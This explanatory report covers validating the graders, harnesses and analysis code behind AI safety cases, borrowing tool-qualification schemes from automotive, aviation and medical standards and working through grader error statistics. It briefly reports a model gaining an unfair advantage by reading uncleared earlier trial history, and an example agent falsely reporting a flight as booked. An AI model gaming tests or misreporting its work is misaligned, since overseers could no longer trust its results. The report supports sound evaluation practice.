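# Validating the graders, harnesses and analysis code behind AI safety cases

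## From a test run to a safety claim

A safety case is an organised argument that uses evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Safety cases first appeared formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, and later spread to aviation, defence and self-driving cars. Writers on AI still use the wording of a British defence standard, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to concern one application in one operating environment (UK Ministry of Defence, *Safety Case*).

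In AI, the term "safety case" is mostly used for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. The arguments are the reasons the objectives hold, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case applies. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes an evaluation report that covers the method, the results and the evaluation script.

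The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the arguments show otherwise. A safety case must also reach a conclusion about an outcome. Buhl and colleagues do not count "We tested the model with the best available techniques" as a safety case, because it describes a process. The same goes for "we scored the answers with a widely used grader". Critics they cite complain that safety cases give false assurance, because adequate ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

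Some developers now use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Such decisions rest partly on numbers that software produces.

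### One answer through the chain

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a chat model to the public and claims that fewer than 1% of the model's answers to a defined set of requests are harmful. The developer has written down which requests belong to the set, in what proportions, and what makes an answer harmful. The developer draws 10,000 requests from the set, gives each to the model once, and has a program grade the answers. The program flags 150 answers (1.5%) as harmful, so the claim appears to fail.

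One of the 10,000 requests is a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The request and the rule for grading the answer together make up a task. A program called the harness sends the request to the model, enforces limits on time and length, and records what happened, including any errors, in a transcript. A grader then reads the transcript and assigns a label. In this example the grader is a language model, often called an LLM judge, which follows written instructions for distinguishing a warning about toxic fumes from directions for producing them. Its label becomes a score of 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. Analysis code collects the 10,000 scores, applies some rule to the runs that crashed, and computes the figure of 1.5% with a margin of error. Somebody compares that figure with the 1% threshold, and the comparison goes into the safety case as evidence for or against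 the claim.

An evaluation tool is any software whose output a safety claim depends on. The harness, the grader and the analysis code are all evaluation tools, and an error in any one of them can distort the reported percentage of harmful answers. If the harness cuts every answer off after 200 words, the dangerous part of a long answer may never reach the grader. The grader may mistake a warning for harmful instructions. The analysis code may count each crashed run as a harmless answer, which lowers the percentage. A reader of the safety case could not detect any of these errors from the percentage alone.

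Many tests evaluate agents, which are models that work in steps and use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. The scaffold is the part of the harness that turns a model into an agent (its prompts, action loop, tools and memory). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. In the guide's example, an agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation, so a grader that reads only the transcript could mark a failure as a success. Anthropic uses "evaluation harness" for the whole infrastructure, including grading and aggregation. Here the term covers only the software that runs the tests, because the software for running tests, scoring them and doing the arithmetic can fail in different ways and needs different checks.

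Official guidance on this is recent. NIST, the American standards institute, sought comments on a draft until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". Nine countries and the European Union have since produced the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It advises them to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, and to keep the logs of the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact code version, so that another party can retrace a result. But the guide deals largely with tests of capability, and leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. The developer in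 the example would find advice on how to run a test of how often a model gives harmful answers, but very little on what the resulting number allows them to conclude.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a tool does what its specification says, from validation, which checks whether the tool's output is good enough for a stated purpose. The vocabulary of measurement science, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains, makes the same distinction. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.44 verification* defines verification as objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, and a note adds that not every verification is a validation. For validation, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.45 validation* also requires that the requirements be "adequate for an intended use".

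Suppose the developer's specification requires the grader to return exactly one of two labels for every answer and to apply the current grading instructions. Engineers can verify this in an afternoon with a few hundred test inputs. The grader may pass and still be useless, for instance because the instructions don't cover fraud and many of the requests involve it. Only validation would reveal this, since it compares the labels with what the decision requires.

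A tool's intended use is the decision its output will support, including the models, inputs and error tolerance involved. In the example, the intended use is to decide whether to release one chat model publicly, based on its answers to one set of requests, with a threshold of 1% and room for an error of perhaps a few tenths of a percentage point. A team that only wants to know which of two drafts of the model is safer could use a much cruder grader, provided that it treats both drafts alike. JCGM gives an example from chemistry, in which a laboratory ordinarily uses a procedure to measure nitrogen in water and may also validate it for nitrogen in human serum. Success with water gives some reason to expect success with serum, but the laboratory still has to validate the procedure for serum.

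### How to describe a grader's errors

To validate a grader, one compares its output with reference labels, which are careful human judgements. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), a study of chatbot answers to patients' questions, shows a common way of making them. Two medically trained annotators rated 88 pilot conversations, and adjudication settled their disagreements. The annotators gave the same rating for the quality of an answer's safety guidance in only 56.8% of conversations. Even careful human judgements contain errors when the material is hard.

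Two numbers describe how a grader's labels differ from the reference labels. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that the grader flags:

sensitivity = harmful outputs flagged ÷ all harmful outputs

A grader that flags 45 of 50 harmful answers has a sensitivity of 90%. Specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that the grader leaves unflagged:

specificity = harmless outputs left unflagged ÷ all harmless outputs

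A grader that leaves 970 of 1,000 harmless answers alone has a specificity of 97%.

The denominators of a grader's error rates are easy to get wrong. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of temporal and linguistic vulnerabilities in language models, compared an automated safety judge with two human experts on 270 answers. The judge missed 26 answers that the experts considered harmful and wrongly flagged 10 others. The study divides both counts by all 270 answers, giving a "false negative rate" of 9.6% and a "false positive rate" of 3.7%. The first count should be divided by the number of harmful answers and the second by the number of harmless ones. The study also states that the experts confirmed 94.4% of the judge's flags, which implies roughly 195 harmful answers and 75 harmless ones. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged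 about 13% of the harmless ones, so its sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%. Anyone who applied the published false positive rate to a set of requests where harm is rare would expect far too few false alarms.

### The direction of an error

A safety case can still hold when a tool makes errors, as long as its readers know the direction and size of those errors. The judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had more false negatives than false positives, so the study presents its attack success rates as lower bounds, and the true rates were probably higher. The judge in the cancer study was also lenient. Its ratings matched at least one of the two annotators 86.2% of the time overall, but it classed 61 of the 88 conversations as "Strong", the top category, compared with 42 after human adjudication. An agreement rate cannot show that most of the judge's disagreements with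 the humans were in the lenient direction.

Errors in a harness can also bias scores in one direction. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research. Anthropic reports that a researcher then found a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", ambiguous task descriptions, and tasks with a random element that made exact reproduction impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. The two scores don't separate the effect of the repairs from that of the new scaffold. The first score understated the model's research skill. If thebenchmark had tested a dangerous skill, a safety case that argues from inability could have cited the 42% and given false reassurance.

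A model may also underperform because of how a provider serves it. The International Network warns that providers can offer the same model with materially different capabilities, for example after compressing its weights to save memory, and that the damage is hard to see in aggregate results. Poor prompts also make models underperform. Other faults inflate scores. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw its model gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of earlier trials, which the harness had failed to clear.

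A grader that is too strict can make a model look more or less safe, depending on what it grades. If it is too strict about harm, it flags innocent answers and makes the model look less safe. If it is too strict about correctness in a test of dangerous capability, it rejects working solutions and makes the model look safer than it is. It is therefore more useful to classify faults by their effect on the safety claim than by whether the grader is strict or lenient. Graders that miss harm and harnesses that keep a model from showing what it can do both favour the claim. These faults are the most worrying because they let an unsafe system pass with a good score. Over-flagging works against the claim, which can hold back a system that deserved release, and it takes up reviewers' time.

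The grader behind the developer's 150 flags could be making either kind of error. If it flags many harmless answers, the true share of harmful ones may be below 1% and the claim may be right, but if it misses many harmful answers, the true share may be well above 1.5%. Most graders make both kinds of error, so the developer can estimate the true share from the flags only by measuring the grader's errors against human labels.

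### Three questions about evaluation tools

Before basing a safety claim on a new tool, the developer needs to know what justification the tool requires. A grader whose results determine whether a model is released needs more scrutiny than a script that draws a chart, and someone has to decide how much is enough for each.

Tools also change. Suppose the company behind the grading model withdraws it, and the replacement flags 90 of the same 10,000 answers. The figure falls from 1.5% to 0.9%, below the threshold, although the chat model has not changed. At some point, a change of tool becomes a change in the method of measurement, and old and new figures are no longer comparable. The developer needs a way to tell when this has happened.

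Validation is expensive, so people will want to reuse the results. A grader that did well on English answers from last year's model might next be used on Spanish answers, on a newer model or with a stricter threshold. The earlier validation may not hold in these cases, just as a chemical test validated on water may not work on serum. A new language model may also go wrong in ways that no one has yet labelled.

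## How much evidence a tool needs before it is relied on

Safety engineers were deciding how far to trust their software tools long before language models were used as graders. A brake controller can be dangerous because a compiler translated sound code wrongly or a test program missed a bug. A large project uses dozens of tools, and nobody can examine all of them in depth. Engineering standards therefore require more evidence for a tool when its failure could do more damage and, in some industries, when the failure is less likely to be noticed in time. Tool qualification is the process of showing that a project may rely on a tool.

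### Impact and detection in ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires car makers and their suppliers to evaluate every software tool they use to develop a safety-related product, including small helper scripts. The standard prescribes the content of the evaluation report but leaves the procedure largely open. In *Determining Potential Errors in Tool Chains*, Wildmoser, Philipps and Slotosch describe their procedure, which draws on their work on an automotive supplier's complete tool chain. They list the tools, then study the development process and interview users to record what people use each tool for. They evaluate each use separately, since a program that does trivial work in one place can do critical work in another.

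An engineer then considers whether a failure of the tool in each use could put a safety-related fault into the product or leave such a fault undetected. The use has tool impact level TI2 if either could happen, and TI1, meaning no impact, otherwise.

For a TI2 use, the engineer lists the ways the tool could fail and looks for steps in the project that would prevent or expose each failure. The tool error detection level is TD1 if the engineer has high confidence that these steps would work, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. Impact and detection together determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 use is always TCL1, while a TI2 use takes the same number as its detection level, so TD3 gives TCL3. Despite the name, a higher TCL means the engineer has less reason for confidence and more left to prove. A TCL1 use requires no qualification.

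Wildmoser and colleagues give the example of a program that packs a product's files into an archive for release. The program has impact because it could corrupt a file. If engineers unpack the archive and use another program to compare every file with the original, they will detect any corruption, so the packing program may need no qualification.

Before choosing checks, engineers need to list the ways a tool could fail. They can work through the tool's internal functions, or they can apply guide words from hazard analysis, such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong", to each of its outputs. Wildmoser and colleagues found that working through functions took significantly more effort, partly because outsiders often do not know how a tool's functions depend on one another. The output-based method suits a language-model grader because nobody can break the grader down into neat functions. Too many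 harmful labels mean false alarms, and too few mean missed harm. The guide words also work for the harness, where too few transcripts mean lost runs and a wrong transcript might be one that stops halfway through an answer.

ISO 26262 accepts four methods of qualifying a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. A project can show increased confidence from use (a documented record of good service in comparable work), evaluate the vendor's development process, validate the tool by testing it against requirements that reflect its purpose, or choose a tool developed to a safety standard. The preferred method depends on the product's automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). For a TCL3 tool, the standard highly recommends a service record or an evaluation of the development process at levels A and B, and validation or development to a safety standard at levels C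 and D. For a TCL2 tool, it highly recommends validation or development to a safety standard only at level D.

Validation is the only one of the four methods that is realistic for most language-model graders. Vendors replace their models too quickly for a long service record to build up. Outsiders can rarely inspect how a vendor trained a model, and the safety standards for software development were written for conventional code.

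### The scheme applied to the example

In an AI safety case, the safety claim takes the place of the car component. An evaluation tool has impact if its failure could make a false claim look true.

Suppose the developer of the chat model has a script that draws a chart of harmful answers by topic for an appendix. The people who decide on release take the 1.5% figure from the analysis code and ignore the chart. The script doesn't affect their decision, so it is TI1 and TCL1. If they read the percentage off the chart instead, the script would become TI2. But anyone could check the chart against the underlying figures in a minute, which would justify TD1 and leave the script at TCL1.

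The harness has impact, because it can hide harmful answers from the grader. If it cuts answers off after 200 words, the developer can easily catch this by searching for transcripts that end at the limit, and can claim TD1 for that failure. A fault is harder to notice when the serving software runs a compressed copy of the chat model that behaves slightly differently from the version meant for release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate substantial discrepancies, but this could easily miss a small change in how often the model gives harmful answers. One failure that is hard to detect is enough to lower the whole tool's rating, so this harness is rated TD2 or TD3 and needs qualification.

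The harmful answers a grader misses can lead to a wrong decision even if people check every answer it flags. Suppose 120 of 10,000 answers are harmful (1.2%), which makes the claim false. The grader flags 90 of them, a sensitivity of 75%, along with 60 harmless answers, for a total of 150 flags, or 1.5%. That figure is too high but leads to the right decision. People then read the flagged answers and correctly remove all 60 false alarms, so the developer reports 90 harmful answers, or 0.9%, and the claim appears to hold. The new figure is too low and leads to the wrong decision, because nobody has read the 30 harmful answers that the grader missed.

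Reading the flagged answers therefore justifies TD1 for false alarms, but it doesn't help detect harmful answers that the grader missed. These misses are the dangerous error here because they favour the safety claim. Their detection stays at TD3, so the grader is TCL3 despite the human review.

To improve detection, people must also read answers that the grader left unflagged. In the example, 30 of the 9,850 unflagged answers are harmful, or about one in 330. A random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 40% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 4% of the time. The developer could also plant known harmful answers among the 10,000 and count how many the grader flags. This takes much less reading, but it tests only the kinds of harm that the developer thought to plant.

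### Tools that can only miss errors

Aviation and industrial control demand less of a tool that can only miss an error than of one that can introduce an error. DO-330, the aviation document on tool qualification, has five levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. Its companion for airborne software, DO-178C, assigns the level according to what the tool does and how critical the software is. A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, such as a compiler, needs TQL-1 for the most critical software (level A) and TQL-4 for level D. A tool that can only miss an error needs TQL-5, unless the software is level A or B and the project uses the tool's results to justify dropping or reducing other work, such as a separate check. In that case it needs TQL-4. A tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output.

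IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, sorts development tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, generates nothing that can contribute to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it may fail to reveal a defect but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that can contribute to the executable code. A project must assess how heavily it relies on each T2 or T3 tool and how that tool might fail. Only T3 tools also require evidence that they conform to their specification or documentation.

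By these rules, a grader would be a T2 tool and would usually need only TQL-5. The lighter treatment makes sense for an aircraft, because other people have reviewed the requirements and the code and run other tests, which may catch a bug that one test program misses. In the developer's safety case, the grader's count is nearly all the evidence. ISO 26262 fits this situation better, since it treats missing a fault as seriously as introducing one. The aviation rule about dropping other checks is also relevant, because a developer who cites a low automated score as a reason to skip adversarial testing by people relies more on the grader and should have to provide more evidence that it works.

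The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a simpler scheme for software that medical device makers use in production and quality control, though not for software inside the devices. In its guidance on computer software assurance, finalised in September 2025, the FDA advises manufacturers to identify the software's intended use and then ask whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If it could, the software has a high process risk and the manufacturer should test it more rigorously, typically with written steps and expected results. For other software, testers may explore without a prepared script. The manufacturer records the intended use, the risk decision, the tests, any problems and the conclusion.

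The FDA's approach would spare the developer a lot of paperwork for the plotting script, and it would rightly put the grader in the high-risk group. But the developer would still have to work out which of the grader's errors matters most. If they tested equally for false alarms and missed harm, half of their effort could go to the less dangerous error.

### What guidance on AI evaluation asks for

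The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a guide for outside evaluators that contains many of the same checks but does not scale them to risk. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources introduced the guide to Australian readers on 24 July 2026 in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The Network regards comparing automated grades with human judgements on a representative sample as one of the most important procedural differences between human and automated grading. It also advises evaluators to check the grader for bias, to consider several judges or several sets of grading instructions, and to weigh a language-model grader against a rule-based one. Programs that scan transcripts for cheating also need validation against human labels.

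The Network asks evaluators to keep the judge's logs and the commit hash, an identifier for one exact state of the code. The logs let a reviewer look up the label that the judge gave to any of the 10,000 answers, and the hash lets the reviewer find the program that produced the figure. Without these records, a reviewer who suspects a fault may be unable to tell whether it lies in the judge or in the code around it.

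The Network sets no minimum sample size or acceptable error rate for a grader, and its advice is the same whether the result will decide a public release or appear in a ranking. It acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, and describes which items they should prioritize as an open question. The two questions about tool impact in ISO 26262 offer part of an answer. These evaluators should focus on the tools that could hide a danger, and above all on failures that nobody would otherwise notice.

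The guide also excludes the kind of test that the developer in the example is running. How often a chat model gives harmful answers is a question of propensity (how the model is inclined to behave), which is out of scope. If some of the requests try to get around the model's refusals, the test is also a test of safeguards, which are out of scope too. The guide excludes tests of agents as well, although the Network adds that the guide's practices apply to many of them. The reasons for validating a judge apply equally to a test of propensity, but the developer cannot cite the guide as recognised practice for one.

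NIST released AI 800-2, its draft on automated benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026, and it still appears to be a draft. The Network's guide cites the initial public version. In November, the responsible centre at NIST opened comments on a different draft with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for benchmark scores.

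NIST AI 800-2 is voluntary guidance on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University support its advice to release transcripts and qualify claims based on results. They also urge NIST to borrow from aviation, nuclear power and industrial control. Before an aircraft system enters service, it must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure, and the researchers would like similar thresholds to inform AI deployment.

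The Princeton comment, which examines the reliability of AI systems, concludes that grading errors can distort measures of reliability more severely than measures of accuracy. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, some answer keys were wrong. An agent that solved such a task and was confident of its answer looked overconfident, because the grader marked the answer as a failure. When the researchers kept only tasks that they had verified, scores for how well agents predict their own success improved for almost every agent. A grader that is good enough for one measure may therefore be inadequate for another on the same test.

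The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) has more force because developers who sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of its Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is true of the test and not caused by a flaw in the method. It has external validity if it carries over to real conditions, and it is reproducible if others can get it again. A grader undermines internal validity if it misses a quarter of the harmful answers, and reproducibility if its provider has withdrawn it. These requirements apply to the evaluation as a whole, so the developer still has to decide what standard each tool must meet.

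### MedJUDGE, a proposal with risk tiers

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) proposes scaling the evidence required for a language-model judge. Under MedJUDGE, a hospital or research group first assigns its judge to a tier according to how the output could affect patients, and the tier determines the requirements. The framework is designed to fill gaps found in a review of 49 studies that used such judges in healthcare. In 13 of them, no human expert took part in validating the judge, and in the other 36, the median number of experts was three. Of all 49 studies, 36 reported no tests for bias, and none checked whether a judge's scores stayed stable over time.

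| | Tier A (low risk) | Tier B (moderate risk) | Tier C (high risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the judge | Research and education | Clinical support, with mandatory human verification | Direct influence on patient care |
| Expert validation | Panel at a single site | Specialists at several sites | Several institutions, with replication |
| Monitoring | Fixed versions and logged dates | Recalibration every quarter | Continuous statistical monitoring |
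| Tests against manipulation | Not required | Hidden instructions in the text (prompt injection) | Full adversarial testing |

At every tier, the judge must pass three tests of consistency. Its scores should vary by less than 5% when someone changes either the order of the material or the scoring scale. The correlation between its scores and the length of the answers should be below 0.2 on samples of controlled quality, so that length explains less than 4% of the variation. Li and colleagues describe these thresholds as starting points that nobody has yet validated on clinical tasks. At Tiers B and C, the judge can't be deployed if any critical kind of bias remains untested. One of the further tests uses known errors to check whether the judge can distinguish minor errors from life-threatening ones.

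MedJUDGE is more specific than the official AI guidance about who should validate a judge and how often. It is still a conceptual framework, and only one of the 49 studies had reached production, so there is little experience to test it against. Its thresholds would also be too loose for the developer in the example. A judge whose scores shift by 4% when someone reorders the material could still be useful for ranking clinical summaries, but an error of half a percentage point could change whether the chat model meets a 1% threshold.

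The tiers also depend on human verification. Li and colleagues place many uses in Tier B because a person must check the output before clinical use, and they treat this check as the main protection for patients. It protects patients well if the person sees every case, but if the judge selects the cases, the check has the same weakness as reading only flagged answers, and Tier B would be too lenient.

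### Whether a language model can be qualified like other tools

All of these engineering schemes were developed around conventional software, and they are harder to apply to a language-model grader because its correct output is often unspecified. Wildmoser and colleagues define a tool failure as an unexpected output, which assumes that someone knows what output to expect. For a compiler, the definition of the programming language specifies what a translated program should do. For the archive program, comparing files shows whether the output is correct. No equivalent test exists for judging whether an answer is harmful. The developer's grading instructions cover many cases and human readers must decide the rest, but people disagree. On complex clinical reasoning, Li and colleagues found that judges agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. When a grader disagrees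 with a human label, the label may be wrong.

Engineers can also more easily identify when a conventional tool fails. Wildmoser and colleagues imagine a version of the archive program that corrupts files over four gigabytes in one compression mode, which users can avoid once they know about the fault. A language-model grader, by contrast, may catch one harmful answer and miss another that is nearly identical, or give the same answer different labels on two runs. The Network notes that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice, for example because of how the provider groups requests. The provider may also change how it serves the model, so that a grader the developer validated in March behaves differently in June.

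Under ISO 26262, qualification covers only a particular version of a tool in a particular configuration, for particular uses. Testing laboratories working under ISO/IEC 17025 validate their methods for stated applications, and drug regulators accept a measurement tool only for a stated "context of use". The developer can define the grader just as narrowly, as one dated version of the grading model with one set of instructions and fixed settings, applied to English answers from one chat model. The requirement can be statistical, for instance that the grader must flag at least 95% of the answers that a panel of human readers considers harmful. This does not fully specify harm, but it is testable and covers what the release decision depends on.

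A tool can also qualify despite random variation in its results. Laboratories rely on instruments whose readings differ slightly each time because they know how large the differences are. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times to measure how consistently agents behave, and the developer could measure the grader's consistency by having it label the same answers five times.

The reply is persuasive only if the configuration stays fixed. A developer who runs the grading model on its own machines has the most control over changes, but the Network considers faulty serving a particular risk for self-hosted models. A developer who rents the model can insist on a dated version and, before each use, run the grader on a fixed set of answers with known labels. If the set contains 200 harmful answers and the grader flagged 150 of them during validation, a fall to 120 would be obvious, while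 a fall to 146 could be ordinary variation between runs. The quarterly recalibration in Tier B of MedJUDGE would be too slow, since a change could go unnoticed for almost three months.

A fixed configuration can also have faults that nobody has imagined. Wildmoser and colleagues concede that engineers can rarely tell whether their list of possible failures is complete, because they do not know how many failures exist. A broad entry such as "the grader fails" covers everything but is too vague to test. Engineers could test a narrower entry, such as "the grader misses harmful advice in answers of more than 1,000 words", but similar entries are possible for every topic, language and style of writing. The developer can avoid part of this problem by validating the grader on a random sample of answers to the requests named in the claim. Common kinds of answer will tend to appear in the sample in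 their true proportions, even if nobody thought to list them. But a kind of harm that appears in one answer in 5,000 will probably be absent from a sample of 1,000.

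## Measuring a grader's errors against human labels

To learn how many of the 150 flags are false alarms and how much harm the grader missed, the developer needs people to label some of the answers. Whether their labels can support a claim about 1% depends on how many answers they read and how they choose them.

### Fixing the rubric and drawing the sample

A rubric is the written set of rules for assigning a label. The developer's rubric must settle, for example, whether an answer is harmful if it names two cleaning products that react but gives no quantities. The human labelers and the grader should use the same rubric, because otherwise a difference in definition will look like a mistake by the grader. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) recommends that graders only decide pass or fail on specific criteria, since scales from 1 to 5 leave more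 room for subjective bias. A pass-or-fail label also suits a claim about the percentage of harmful answers.

Drafting a rubric takes trial and error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators may refine a rubric on early outputs if they document each change, but warns against tuning a test on the data that produces the final result. If a developer adjusts the instructions until the grader matches the human labels, then reports the match on those same labels, the grader will look more accurate than it is. The developer could instead write the rubric and the grader's instructions using a few hundred pilot answers, freeze both, and leave those answers out of the validation.

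The developer should draw the validation sample at random from all 10,000 answers behind the claim, including unflagged ones. A simple random sample of 1,600 would contain only about 24 flagged answers, so the developer may prefer to label all 150 flagged answers and a random portion of the other 9,850. This is valid as long as the calculations correct for the uneven sampling.

Suppose people read all 150 flagged answers and find 51 harmful, then read 3,000 of the unflagged ones and find 4 harmful. Pooling the labels gives a sensitivity of 51 out of 55, or 93%. But each unflagged answer in the sample represents about 3.3 in the full set, so the 4 misses represent about 13, and the sensitivity is about 51 out of 64, or 80%. Pooling also underestimates specificity, at 96.8% instead of 99.0%.

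### Human labels and their errors

At least two people should label each answer without seeing each other's labels or the grader's. Someone who knows that the grader flagged an answer may read it more suspiciously. In *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a way of making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, the annotators also did not know which model had produced an answer or which defence was active.

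The developer then measures how well the annotators agree. The overall agreement rate is nearly useless when harm is rare. If two people label 1,000 answers and each marks 10 as harmful, but only 5 of those are the same answers, they agree on 99% of all answers. They agree on only a third of the 15 answers that at least one of them marked as harmful. The developer should report this second figure as well, since the claim is about harmful answers.

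Small human error rates matter for the same reason. Suppose annotators wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful. Among 3,000 unflagged answers, they would mark about 15 harmless ones along with the 4 that are harmful. The developer would then estimate that the grader had missed about 62 harmful answers instead of 13, and the estimated share of all answers that are harmful would rise from 0.64% to 1.1%. A second, independent reading of every answer that any annotator marks as harmful would remove many of these errors and take little work, because there are few such answers. Annotators can also overlook harm, which makes the estimate too low, so some of the answers that everyone marked as harmless need another reading too.

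*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) shows that a first pass of human labels can contain many errors. The human labels disagreed with the automated grader on 84 answers. Only the human labelled 74 of these as successful attacks, and only the grader labelled the other 10 that way. Reviewers relabelled all 84 without seeing either earlier verdict and overturned 18 of the human labels (21%), including 16 of the 74 apparent misses by the grader.

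This second pass improved the reference labels, but it also favoured the grader. Every label the reviewers changed turned a disagreement into an agreement, and nobody reread the answers on which the human and the grader had agreed. If both had missed the same harmful answer, the error stayed in the data. A developer who rechecks disagreements should therefore also recheck a random sample of agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that the reviewers can't tell them apart.

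Two careful readers may apply the rubric correctly and still disagree about whether a vague answer about explosives is harmful. If many disagreements involve the same point, the developer can add a rule to the rubric and have people label a fresh sample. If the disagreement persists, the developer can calculate the rate of harmful answers under both a strict and a lenient reading. Suppose 0.4% of answers are called harmful by every annotator and 1.1% by at least one. A claim that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful then holds under the first definition but not the second, so the developer has to state in the safety case which definition it uses and why.

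Some answers are hard to judge, which limits how accurate any grader can be. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how models respond to attempts to get around their safeguards. Its grader was the best of the combinations tested, and its designers had tuned it to miss as few hazardous answers as possible, but it still missed 16.4% of them and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Answers to such attempts are harder than ordinary ones for both graders and trained annotators to judge, particularly when the text is encoded or written as a story. Disagreement among people also limits how closely a grader can match human labels.

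### Intervals for sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity calculated from a sample are only estimates, so each needs a confidence interval. A method for making 95% intervals produces ranges that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For a share *s* that comes from *n* labelled answers, the margin on either side is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(*s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *n*)

If specificity is about 0.99 and the developer wants to know it to within half a percentage point, then 0.005 = 1.96 × √(0.0099 ÷ *n*), so *n* is about 1,500 harmless answers. A margin of a quarter of a point takes four times as many, or about 6,000. The formula becomes unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors. Formulas such as the Wilson interval, which *AI Security Leaderboard* uses for its error rates, work better in that case.

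Nearly every answer in a random sample is harmless, so harmful answers are harder to collect. With 100 harmful answers and a sensitivity of 80%, the margin of error on the sensitivity is 8 percentage points. But if 0.63% of answers are harmful, people would have to read about 16,000 random answers to find 100 harmful ones, and the developer has only 10,000. Some of the harmful examples would have to come from elsewhere, such as earlier models or deliberate attacks, and the grader's sensitivity may be higher or lower on those.

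### Correcting the reported rate

The flags come from two groups of answers. The grader flags harmful answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and it flags harmless ones at a rate of 1 − specificity:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

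true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 1.5% flagged, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.005 ÷ 0.79, or 0.63%. In terms of answers, about 99 of the 150 flags are false alarms and 51 are correct. Since the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, those 51 imply a total of about 63. Small changes in specificity have a large effect on this result:

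| Specificity | False alarms | Correct flags | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| 99.0% | 99 | 51 | 0.63% |
| 99.5% | 49 | 101 | 1.26% |

A difference of half a percentage point in specificity therefore determines whether the 1% claim holds. Higher specificity makes the model look worse, because fewer of the flags are false alarms. Sensitivity matters much less in this example. With specificity at 99%, sensitivity would have to fall from 80% to 51% before the estimate reached 1%.

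The formula can also return a negative number. If the developer estimated specificity at 98%, the result would be −0.64%, which most people would report as zero. A negative result usually means the specificity estimate is too low for these answers, perhaps because the harmless answers in the validation were unusually hard to grade. It is not good evidence that the model never gives a harmful answer.

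Correcting for a grader's errors can change which of several results looks worst. *A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* reports a case in which the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest after adjustment for the grader's false positives.

### An interval for the corrected rate

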